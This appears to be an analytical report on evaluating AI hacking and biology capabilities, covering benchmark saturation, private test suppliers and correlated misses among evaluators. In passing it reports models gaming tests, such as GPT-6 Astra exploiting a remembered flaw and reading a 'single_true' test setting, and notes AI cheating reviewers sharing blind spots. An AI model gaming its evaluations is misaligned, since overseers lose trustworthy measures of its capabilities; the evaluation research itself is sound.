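| GPT-5 | 73.5% | CAISI | 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89% | Anthropic | 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% | Anthropic | 35 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | Anthropic | 35 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100% | Anthropic | 35 |

Part of the rise comes from more generous testing, since the Stanford team allowed only one attempt of 15 steps. Anthropic also found that its scoring software had marked some correct answers wrong, so the older Claude scores may differ from those it first published. Such errors matter most near the top of the scale. If the software wrongly fails 4% of correct answers, a perfect model scores 96%, and readers may think the benchmark can still measure progress.

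According to AI World, Anthropic had already called Cybench saturated in the card for Claude Opus 4.6, before Mythos Preview came out. Anthropic still ran the benchmark on Mythos Preview, but said in that model's card that it was considering whether to keep reporting capture-the-flag results.

### What a full score can and cannot show

A perfect score is good evidence that a model can reliably solve challenges like the ones in the test. It is weaker evidence about new challenges, because the test has only 35. A model that fails 8% of similar challenges would still get a perfect score about one time in 20, since $0.92^{35} \approx 0.05$.

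*FrontierCyber*, which introduces a harder test from the security company Irregular, lists other uses for saturated suites. Researchers can use them to compare smaller models, measure specific skills and detect when a model has lost an ability. If a model that used to score 100% drops to 80%, then the model, its safeguards or the test setup has changed.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the independent tester Vals AI ran Claude Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Fable scored 93.18% when an older model answered the questions that Fable's safeguards blocked, and 55.56% when Vals AI counted those questions as failures. The familiar test was still useful for measuring how much the safeguards interfered with ordinary science.

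A saturated test cannot show how far a model's ability extends beyond it. UK AISI and CAISI estimate cyber ability with a form of item response theory, on a scale where 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. If a model solves an easy task 99% of the time, one that is 400 points ahead solves it 99.9% of the time, a difference too small to notice. But on a harder task that the weaker model solves 10% of the time, the stronger one succeeds 53% of the time.

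Cybench did not show the gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, because both scored 100%. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that on a harder benchmark, ExploitGym, Opus 4.6 succeeded on 15 tasks and Mythos Preview on 157.

Saturation also confused the public argument about Mythos Preview. Some sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of hacking benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that many of those benchmarks were close to saturated, and that some of the comparisons had used an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks, including newer ones, and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend and GPT-5.5 three months ahead. The ranges for these estimates overlap (3 to 13 months and 1 to 5), so the size of Mythos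 Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 is uncertain.

A test can saturate well below 100%. ExploitGym's developers told Epoch AI that only 60–70% of the vulnerabilities in ExploitGym allow the attack that the test requires. A model that scores 60% might therefore have almost nothing left to solve.

### The tests that replaced Cybench

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it knew of no public benchmark hard enough to measure the model's ability to write exploits, which are programs that use a software flaw to do something unauthorised. Two such benchmarks appeared within about a month, and evaluators also turned to private tests.

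| Test | What the model must do | Owner | Who has reported results | Are the tasks public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Exploit known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Bugcrowd | Anthropic, OpenAI, UK AISI and CAISI | Yes |
| ExploitGym | Exploit known flaws in a wider range of software | A group led by UC Berkeley | Anthropic, OpenAI | Yes |
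| CyScenarioBench | Carry out an attack in several stages | Irregular | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta | No |
| FrontierCyber | Find a way into real software and devices | Irregular | Irregular and OpenAI | Examples only |
| Simulated networks | Attack a company or industrial network | UK AISI | UK AISI and CAISI | No |

Lee and Brumley (2026) argue in *ExploitBench* that existing benchmarks counted a crash as a successful attack, which hid the hardest part of the work. An attacker who can crash a program may still be far from controlling it. ExploitBench therefore gives partial credit for 16 capabilities. The easiest is reaching the faulty code, and the hardest is arbitrary code execution, or running any program the attacker likes. For each of 41 flaws, the model receives the flawed software and the patch that fixed it, and must work out how to exploit the flaw.

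ExploitGym originally had 898 flaws from the Linux operating system, Chrome's JavaScript engine and many smaller projects. It gives no partial credit, and the model has to run unauthorised code and retrieve a secret string. An AI judge then checks that it used the intended flaw. The benchmark grew out of CyberGym, an earlier test of whether models can reproduce known flaws. Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026) credits UC Berkeley with directing the work.

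UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes two tests that require longer attacks. One is a 32-step attack on a company network, called The Last Ones, and the other is a seven-step attack on industrial equipment. With the same limit of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps and Opus 4.6 completed 9.8.

By July 2026, several models could finish all 32 steps when given up to 100 million tokens. Of the two most reliable, one succeeded in six of ten attempts and the other in seven. The test network has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so finishing shows that a model can take over a small, poorly protected network, but doesn't show that it can take over a well-defended one.

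### ExploitBench becomes the new common test

Lee and Brumley published ExploitBench on 13 May 2026. Anthropic reported results nine days later, Epoch AI added them to its index in June, and UK AISI and CAISI used the benchmark in July. OpenAI had adopted it by the release of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic lists both ExploitBench and ExploitGym among its cyber evaluations in the card for Mythos 5.1.

Cybench took time to build up a list of published scores, but ExploitBench and ExploitGym had scores for leading models almost from the start, partly because AI developers helped. Anthropic itself ran the Claude models on ExploitBench and gave the records to the benchmark's creators, who verified the results. Security researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google contributed to ExploitGym.

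The Kimi K3 assessment shows why a ready-made public test is attractive. Moonshot AI released the model on 16 July and planned to let anyone download it by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their findings on 23 July. Moonshot's hosting of the model limited which tests they could run, and ExploitBench was the only benchmark they used to estimate its overall cyber ability.

Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench. GLM-5.2, previously the most capable downloadable model at hacking, scored 24%. Kimi K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20. If ExploitBench had counted only complete attacks, Kimi K3 would have scored zero, and the institutes could not have seen how far it got.

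The simulated network gave a more worrying result. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, although it had not shown that it could write a complete browser exploit. The network has weaknesses that an attacker can use without one, so an evaluator with only the ExploitBench result might have underestimated what the model could do to a badly protected company.

ExploitBench did not last long as a measure of the strongest models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 100% in September, less than four months after the benchmark's release. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the result may be inflated because the model had probably seen old flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then used a different one from memory.

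OpenAI responded by building a private version from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after the model's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0% on this version, according to noze's launch review, *GPT-6 Astra*. Memory alone may not explain the drop from 100%, because the newer flaws could be harder to exploit and the two scores may count partial progress differently. Astra also discovered two previously unknown flaws while working on the new tasks, which it could not have done just by recalling old answers.

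Tests can also saturate without contamination. SRE-Bench, which OpenAI first used in the Astra card, asks models to work out what software does without seeing its source code. Its challenges are based on 19 programs written privately so that models could not have seen them. Astra still solved 99.2% of the challenges when given four attempts at each.

The new public tests also overlap on V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome. Every ExploitBench task concerns V8, as do 181 of the 869 tasks in the current version of ExploitGym. SEC-bench Pro, another public suite that OpenAI adopted, covers V8 and the equivalent engine in Firefox. Each choice makes sense because browser engines are important targets with well-documented flaws. But together the tests could measure browser attacks in detail while poorly covering others, such as attacks on industrial equipment.

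### Dependence on a few suppliers

Developers have partly avoided these problems by turning to specialist companies that keep their tests private. According to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, the security company Armadin had concluded by late 2025 that public hacking benchmarks were "useless". Armadin has a commercial interest in this view because it sells testing services, but OpenAI's decision to retire CVE-Bench and its own capture-the-flag test gives it some support. The US government was also setting up a classified testing process, with a deadline of 1 August 2026.

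Irregular supplies two of the five successor tests. For FrontierCyber, it sets up real phones, databases and other systems, gives the model a goal such as reading a protected file, and leaves the model to work out how to get in. Irregular does not plant flaws, so up-to-date systems have no published solution for the model to remember. The company fixes the software versions, starting access and budget in a snapshot. It says to compare models only on the same snapshot at the same time, because old challenges get easier as flaws become public.

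Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 FrontierCyber challenges, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular had sorted the challenges by predicted difficulty.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---:|---:|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. So apart from the seven Elite challenges, the labels are a poor guide to what was difficult for these models. Irregular warns that its predictions can be wrong and checks them against the results, but outsiders can't examine the challenges to find out why a prediction was wrong. The comparison between the two models is more reliable because both attempted the same snapshot.

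Outsiders can check some successes. For example, when a model finds a new flaw in a database, the database's developers can confirm that the flaw exists. But outsiders cannot check a failure, which might mean that the model lacked the skill or that the test was broken.

CyScenarioBench has a similar problem with comparisons. In June 2026, Epoch AI confirmed with Irregular that scores were comparable between companies. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* later reported scores of 76.3% for Mythos 5.2 and 61% for GPT-6 Cyber, and noted that each company's scores are based on "unique tasks". Both statements can be true if Irregular makes task sets of equal difficulty, but readers have to trust Irregular that the 15-point gap reflects the models rather than the tasks.

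Customers that depend on one supplier can also all inherit its blind spots. FrontierCyber does not currently penalise a model for triggering alarms, though Irregular says it could be extended to do so. UK AISI's company network also lacks this penalty. Irregular tests evasion separately, and Astra scored 52% on that measure, compared with 51% for Sol, despite Astra's large gains elsewhere. A customer that looked only at FrontierCyber's total score would miss this weakness.

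OpenAI's own tests of Astra show why a second evaluation is useful. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, meaning systems with all their usual protections in place. But OpenAI's experts gave Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents, and told it to attack a browser and the core of an operating system. Astra broke into a browser build with some protections missing after 29 hours, then adapted the attack to the official version in another 12 hours. It compromised the hardened operating system within 12 hours.

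These results helped persuade OpenAI that Astra had reached the company's highest threshold for cyber risk. Irregular tested without public internet access and used different targets, so its findings do not contradict OpenAI's. But anyone who relied only on Irregular's findings would have thought hardened systems were safer from Astra than they were.

### Who gets to see a private test

To run a private test on a company's model, an evaluator usually has to send the questions to that company's computers. To limit this exposure, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI reasoning puzzles, requires every company whose models it tests to agree not to retain the data. It calls the test tasks "semi-private" because the companies still receive them.

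Anthropic's terms for Claude Fable 5 required all users to let the company keep prompts and answers for 30 days. ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on the model but said it would post the results if it could test without handing over the questions. Some other evaluators also withheld their private questions.

Both positions were reasonable. Anthropic keeps the data to monitor for dangerous use, which is hard to do if it must delete everything immediately. ARC Prize would have risked a leak of the test it uses to compare every company's models, and if it had replaced the leaked questions, new scores could no longer have been compared with those of earlier models.

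The puzzles don't involve hacking or biology, but the owner of a private test for dangerous capabilities faces the same choice, and the test's questions may be hazardous as well as secret. Anthropic has since announced a system that would run its safety checks on data stored by the customer. Until that system is ready, some approved cybersecurity customers can use Mythos 5.2 without the 30-day data retention. An outside evaluator studying another risk may not qualify.

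When a private test does go ahead, it can justify the effort by showing that models still have room to improve. OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, the latest set of puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% on the semi-private tasks with the foundation's standard agent software. Different tasks or software could explain the gap, so both figures may be correct, but a reader who saw only OpenAI's would think the benchmark was saturated.

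### Biology's move to unpublished data

Biology tests have also become less informative, some of them long before scores reached 100%. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says the model outscored every human expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests, yet it scored only about 54% on the Virology Capabilities Test without OpenAI's agent software. That test can still rank models, but it can no longer show how they compare with experts, because no expert scores higher.

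OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench has reached the same stage because models have improved, even though keeping its questions secret protected it from memorisation. Its warning level is 36.4%, the score of an expert who did better than about 80% of those tested. Astra scored 48.4%, or 63.5% after an adjustment for refusals, and OpenAI is considering retiring the test.

In the newest tests, models predict the results of laboratory experiments. OpenAI uses these tests to look for abilities that could help an expert design a new biological threat. Three of the four in the table use unpublished measurements, and the fourth, on packaging, comes from Dyno Therapeutics. OpenAI also ran the first three on a version of Astra without refusals, and the table gives the better result.

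| What the model predicts | Astra's best score | Warning level |
|---|---:|---:|
| How mutations change a human protein | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| How well bat coronaviruses enter different mammals' cells | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| How a virus and its bacterial host evolve (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |
| How well an altered virus shell packages | 0.528 | 0.600 |

Astra did not cross any warning level, but the levels are uncertain. OpenAI set the levels for the three new tests after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it calls them preliminary. Outsiders cannot try the tasks to judge whether the levels make sense.

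Secrecy did not prevent a basic mistake in an earlier private test either. OpenAI asked models which of five proteins would bind to a target, without telling them that only one would. Some versions of Astra learned this from a setting in the test software whose name included "single_true". OpenAI noticed because it read the records, and it has retired the test. When it found a scoring fault in the public SEC-bench Pro, however, it could report it to the maintainers so that other users would benefit.

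SecureBio now plays much the same role in biology as Irregular does in hacking. It tests OpenAI's models before release, and several competing developers include the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio helped create, in their reports. The changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows that Anthropic was still using the test in June. SecureBio chooses its own methods and publishes detailed reports, so readers can check its reasoning even if they can't see the questions.

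SecureBio originally reported that GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 82% of the published performance of a group of biological AI tools, but in OpenAI's later comparison, Sol recovered 69% on the six tasks that Astra attempted. The choice of tasks may explain the difference, but only someone with access to the full test could confirm this.

Biology evaluators also find it harder to replace saturated tests. People find new software flaws all the time, so OpenAI could rebuild ExploitBench from three months of disclosures. New biology data requires someone to run an experiment, sometimes on material that few laboratories are allowed to handle, and to keep the results unpublished until the models have been tested.

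## How much testing organisations should share

Several organisations can test the same model and still miss the same danger if they all rely on one suite or supplier. Using different tests lowers that risk, but it costs more and produces more false alarms. A simple model, using only invented numbers, gives an idea of how large these effects could be.

Suppose each of $n$ evaluators misses a certain hazard with probability $p$. With probability $s$, they all rely on one test, so they all catch the hazard or all miss it. Otherwise they use independent tests. The chance that everyone misses the hazard is

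$$P = sp + (1-s)p^n.$$

The table gives this chance when each evaluator misses the hazard 20% of the time.

| Chance that all rely on one test | Five evaluators | Ten evaluators |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0% | 0.032% | 0.00001% |
| 10% | 2.03% | 2.00% |
| 50% | 10.02% | 10.00% |
| 100% | 20% | 20% |

Even a 10% chance that all five evaluators rely on the same test makes a joint miss about 60 times as likely. Adding five more evaluators then barely reduces the 2% chance of a joint miss, because nearly all of it comes from cases where everyone relies on the same test. In biology and hacking, large developers add tests of their own, so $s$, the chance of relying on one test, is probably well below 100%. It is probably higher among groups that can afford only ready-made suites.

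### One better test or several weaker ones

A funder could spend its money on improving the common test until it misses only 10% of hazards. Or it could leave the common test as it is, missing 20%, and pay for five independent tests that each miss half. In the second case, a hazard escapes everyone with a probability of

$$0.2 \times 0.5^5 \approx 0.006,$$

or about 0.6%. The five extra tests win easily, even though each is much worse than the common one.

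This comparison assumes both options cost the same. Sharing a test avoids paying to build several, so each of the five separate tests would have to be fairly small. But the funder might not need all five. The first extra test cuts joint misses from 20% to 10%, the same rate as the improved common test. The second cuts them to 5%, and the fifth removes only about 0.6 percentage points.

The result also depends heavily on how independent the tests are. If the five new tests are variations on one design and all miss the same half of the hazards, joint misses are 10%, the same as with the improved common test. If they catch nothing that the common test misses, joint misses stay at 20% and the funder has wasted its money.

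A discovery also has to reach someone who can act on it. More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that asks AI companies to give several outside organisations the kind of access their own senior staff have. It also asks companies to let these evaluators publish how their conclusions differ. Otherwise, readers might see a single agreed verdict and never learn that one evaluator had found a problem.

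Government testers can also stop sharing their results. NetNewsLedger's *White House involvement raises questions about independence of U.S. AI testing* (2026) reported in November that a US testing centre, apparently CAISI, had stopped publishing reports. If so, other evaluators can no longer learn from its findings.

### The cost in false alarms

Each additional test is another chance to raise an alarm about a model that is not dangerous. If five independent tests each do this 5% of the time, the chance of at least one false alarm is

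$$1-0.95^5 \approx 0.23.$$

Suppose five in every hundred models are dangerous. The five tests, each of which misses half of the hazards, would raise alarms about nearly all of the dangerous models, but also about 21 or 22 of the 95 safe ones. Around four in five alarms would be false, and a company that has investigated several false alarms may take the next alarm less seriously.

Evaluators could cut false alarms from 23% to about 2% by acting only when at least two of the five tests raise an alarm. However, the five tests together would then miss 19% of hazards instead of 3%. If an alarm from the common test still counted by itself, the share of hazards missed by both the common test and the five would rise from 0.6% to nearly 4%, which is better than the 10% from improving the common test.

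A more cautious approach is to investigate a single alarm before deciding whether to restrict the model. Some alarms come from scoring faults, which an evaluator can often find by reading the records. Others might need an expensive laboratory study. The case for many separate tests is therefore stronger when checking an alarm takes little time or money.

### Separate work is not always independent

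Software engineers once hoped to make critical programs safer by having several teams write the same program separately. The versions would run together and the majority would decide the output. If the teams' mistakes were independent, two versions would rarely fail at the same time.

Knight and Leveson tested this idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 trial cases, because a common set could have filtered out shared faults. The researchers then ran all the versions on a million random inputs.

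Six of the programs never failed, and the worst got 99% of the inputs right. But Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when about 127 would be expected if they failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of those inputs.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four programmers, for example, assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles gives the same result as comparing the angles, which can fail when a computer rounds its numbers. Programmers with different backgrounds still made the same mistakes. The shared faults that the researchers examined first all appeared in programs from both universities, and the version by the most experienced real-time programmer had several faults in common with others.

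The separate versions were still very useful. Based on the published counts, an average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs, and an average pair failed together on about 13. If the failures had been independent, the average pair would have failed together on fewer than one. A second program therefore gave much less protection than independence would have provided, but it was right in about 98% of the cases where the first was wrong.

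Evaluators probably won't get as good a result. The students worked from a precise specification, and their programs rarely failed. Dangerous capability evaluations may each miss a large share of hazards, which makes their misses more likely to overlap. Knight and Leveson also warned that their result might not extend to other programs.

The researchers could count joint failures only because they had a trusted 28th program to compare the others with. Two earlier experiments had assumed that an answer was right whenever two programs agreed on it, which would have hidden any mistake the programs shared. AI evaluators usually have no trusted result to check theirs against, so if five of them report that a model can't help with an attack, a mistake they all made could go unnoticed.

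### Hard cases and shared experts

People working separately can fail together simply because some cases are harder than others. Let $\theta$ be the chance that an evaluator misses a given hazard, and let it vary from one hazard to another with an average of $p$. Two evaluators who work separately both miss with a probability of

$$E[\theta^2] = p^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\theta).$$

The variance is never negative, so differences in difficulty can only increase joint misses. As *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* explains, joint misses increase as difficulty varies more, but engineers rarely know the variance well enough to calculate by how much.

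In another invented example, four-fifths of hazards are easy and each evaluator misses them 5% of the time. The rest are hard and each evaluator misses them 80% of the time. The average is still 20%. But five evaluators now all miss a hazard with a probability of

$$0.8 \times 0.05^5 + 0.2 \times 0.8^5 \approx 0.066.$$

This is about 200 times the figure for fully independent tests, even though the organisations have shared no questions or code. In the first model, a one in three chance that every organisation relies on the same test would be equally bad.

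Using different methods can help because a hazard that is hard to find with one kind of test may be easy to find with another. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* shows that diverse methods reduce joint failures, and that in theory they can fail together even less often than independent methods would. For example, a written biology exam and a laboratory trial might each miss 20% of hazards. If they never miss the same ones, together they miss none, whereas two independent tests would both miss 4%. Five teams that each write a biology exam don't get this advantage, because they all use the same method.

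Besides sharing tests, evaluators often start from the same threat model, an account of who might cause harm, how they would do it and where AI would help them. They may also consult the same specialists. SecureBio, for example, has worked on WMDP, the Virology Capabilities Test and the testing of OpenAI's models. If its experts underestimate one route to a biological weapon, that route could be missing from several tests, even if those tests share no questions. A second test from the same experts would still catch coding mistakes in the first, but someone with a different threat model is more likely to notice the missing route.

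Using AI to write or mark tests could create another shared weakness. Shape of Code also describes a 2026 repeat of the interceptor experiment by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, who used coding agents from five vendors to write programs in Pascal, Python and Rust. The mistakes were not independent in any of the three languages. If they had been, the expected numbers of joint failures would have been 6, 57 and 6 respectively, but the actual numbers were 426, 424 and 424.

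*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found similar overlap in how models answer questions. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time by chance. More accurate models overlapped more, even when they came from different companies. This matters for checks like CAISI's, in which three AI models reviewed each record for cheating, because three reviewers that overlook the same trick are little better than one.

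However, the size of this overlap depends on how researchers measure it. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed such data, allowing for differences in question difficulty. Much of the unexplained agreement disappeared, and some of it reversed. Their method can also understate the overlap. When they looked only at OpenAI's models, it attributed shared mistakes to hard questions, and the overlap became clearer only after they added models from other companies.

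A hazard that testing organisations all miss is equally dangerous whatever the reason, but the remedy depends on why they missed it. If the hazard is hard to find with written questions, having another organisation write more of them won't help much. Evaluators who all work alike may be unable to tell whether a hazard is hard to find or their shared methods overlook it until someone who works differently joins them.

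### Why sensible choices can produce too much sharing

Economists and computer scientists use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that this can make decisions worse even if the algorithm is better than the alternatives.

In one model of hiring, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can use its own ranking of the candidates or a more accurate ranking from a shared algorithm. If both use the algorithm, the second firm to choose gets the candidate the algorithm ranked second. If it used its own ranking instead, it would judge the remaining candidates independently. Under certain conditions, the algorithm can have a level of accuracy at which each firm does best to use it whatever the other does, yet both would hire better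 people on average if neither used it.

Evaluators face a similar choice. Each may be right to prefer a well-checked common test to a rougher one of its own, but if they all use the common test, the group loses an independent check on it. The theorem does not apply to evaluators, because firms compete for candidates, whereas one evaluator can find a hazard without stopping another from finding it.

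Even for hiring, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the market studied. For a severe hazard, however, the chance that everyone fails at once matters more than overall welfare.

Kim and colleagues come closer to that number in a simulation with 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If the firms chose independently, only $0.75^{20}$, or about 0.3%, of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable for the job, so not every rejection was a mistake, but applicants still had far fewer real chances than 20 independent firms would have given them.

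### A small common core

As a compromise, evaluators could share a small core of tests and reserve part of their budgets for new ones. In the earlier example, five evaluators each spent six weeks running the same three suites, so nobody had time to write a test of mass manipulation, which would also have taken six weeks.

If only two of the five evaluators ran the three suites, every result would still get a second check. The other three could each write a new test, one covering manipulation and the others approaching biology and hacking in different ways. But these three would have to rely on the first two's scores, which is safe only if the first two report their settings in enough detail.

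In a milder version, each evaluator runs two of the suites and reserves two weeks. Every suite would still get at least three runs. Two weeks is too short to write the manipulation test, but the five evaluators would have ten weeks between them, which is more than enough. Reserving time may therefore achieve little unless evaluators agree to pool it and decide who writes which test.

The reserved share should favour methods that the common core lacks. Guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automated marking can push evaluators towards whatever a machine can score easily. Yet the guidance, which is itself about automated tests, directs newcomers to the benchmarks already included in Inspect and Moonshot, a similar tool from Singapore, and leaves agent tests, attacks on safeguards and uplift studies to other documents. Those benchmarks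 are a reasonable place for a beginner to start, but directing newcomers to them could strengthen the common core well before anyone agrees on which other tests should accompany it.

The Network plans to cover agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

### Changing the tasks regularly

Evaluators could also keep a common test but rotate its tasks. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, explain when this kind of change helps. They study how often several AI models trained on the same data all fail on the same case. Retraining can help if the failures come from random choices during training. If the data contain no example of the case, retraining on the same data usually does not help, and the models need new, independent data.

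A shared test has the same limitation. Running it ten times averages out a model's good and bad luck but never adds a missing kind of task. Suppose that 2% of all relevant tasks would reveal a certain danger, and that a benchmark contains 40 tasks chosen at random. The chance that it includes none of the revealing ones is

$$0.98^{40} \approx 0.45.$$

Five evaluators who share these 40 tasks have the same 45% chance of never seeing the danger. If each draws its own 40, the chance that all five miss it falls to $0.98^{200}$, or about 2%. Real test writers do not choose tasks at random, though, and if none of them has thought of the danger, a larger pool of tasks won't test for it either.

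Developers already rotate the tasks in hacking tests. When OpenAI rebuilt ExploitBench from newer software flaws, the benchmark became informative again. But the new tasks still tested only whether a model could write exploits, so they didn't measure other risks.

New tasks make it harder to compare scores over time. Evaluators could keep ten of the 40 tasks fixed and use them to estimate whether the other 30 had become harder. CAISI uses item response theory in a similar way to account for missing tasks. The fixed tasks would eventually leak or become too easy, so evaluators would have to replace them gradually.

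### Publishing what a test leaves out

Listing what a benchmark omits takes much less work than building a new test. Yu and colleagues recommend that designers state which risks each benchmark covers, which it excludes and what they assume about how people will use the model. Designers of about a third of the benchmarks in the review had already stated what was missing, which shows that it can be done. Yu and colleagues did not examine whether anyone filled the gaps as a result.

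Someone also has to combine the separate lists for each benchmark. The lists for five benchmarks might all correctly show that long conversations are excluded, and each user might still assume that another test covers them. A registry could prevent this by publishing one table of risks and methods with the empty cells visible. It could not list risks nobody had thought of, so outside critics would need a way to add rows. Yu and colleagues suggest something similar for individual benchmarks, with portals where people submit new failures and receive credit.

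Publishing some gaps in testing is risky because an attacker could learn what nobody checks. According to UK AISI's summary, the Canadian AI Safety Institute favours as much openness as possible but would withhold hazardous datasets and details of how to defeat safeguards. A public table could name a broad topic, such as chemical weapons, while evaluators share the details privately.

### What joint exercises have shown

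Government institutes have already tried testing models together. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a first trial on one model in November 2024. *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2024) calls it a proof of concept. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australia's Department of Industry, 2025) describes a second exercise, which examined whether models follow safety rules in different languages.

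The third and largest exercise tested AI agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that nine members of the Network took part. UK AISI led the strand on hacking, and Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information.

The UK, the EU and Australia tested two models' hacking skills on Cybench and InterCode, both sets of capture-the-flag challenges. Each institute changed different settings, so none had to try every combination. Kenya, Canada and South Korea helped analyse the results. The group found that doubling the budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens added almost no successes for these models, and that making more than five attempts per task did little to reduce uncertainty. Later tests by UK AISI suggest that more capable models may need larger budgets.

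The exercise also showed that cooperation can easily preserve a common weakness. The participants used CAISI's version of Cybench, although the US was not among the nine. The models ran into faults in the test machines, such as missing files, on 13–40% of the tasks they failed. Seah and colleagues think stronger models could have worked around the faults, but the scores may have been too low. The participants found the faults by studying the records. Comparing scores between institutes would not reliably have exposed them, because the institutes shared a setup.

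The fraud and leaks strand had more variety. Its 158 tasks came mostly from seven public benchmarks, but Kenya wrote ten new tasks, about 6% of the total. Members also translated the tasks into eight languages and had speakers of those languages check the results. One model behaved safely in 57.1% of tasks in English but only 47.4% in Farsi, a difference that an English-only test would not have shown.

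The local reviewers also caught mistakes by the AI judges. In Farsi, the two judges disagreed with people on 22% and 27% of cases. The Canadian team also noticed a problem that an automated pass rate would not have shown. Models sometimes seemed safer in Farsi because they failed to use their tools properly, so they might become more dangerous as their Farsi improved.

These exercises were mainly about method, so they did not measure how often several institutes miss the same danger. To measure this in a future exercise, the organisers could plant weaknesses in a model and have each institute look for them with its own tests. The list of planted weaknesses would serve the same purpose as Knight and Leveson's trusted program, and the organisers could count how many weaknesses no institute had found.
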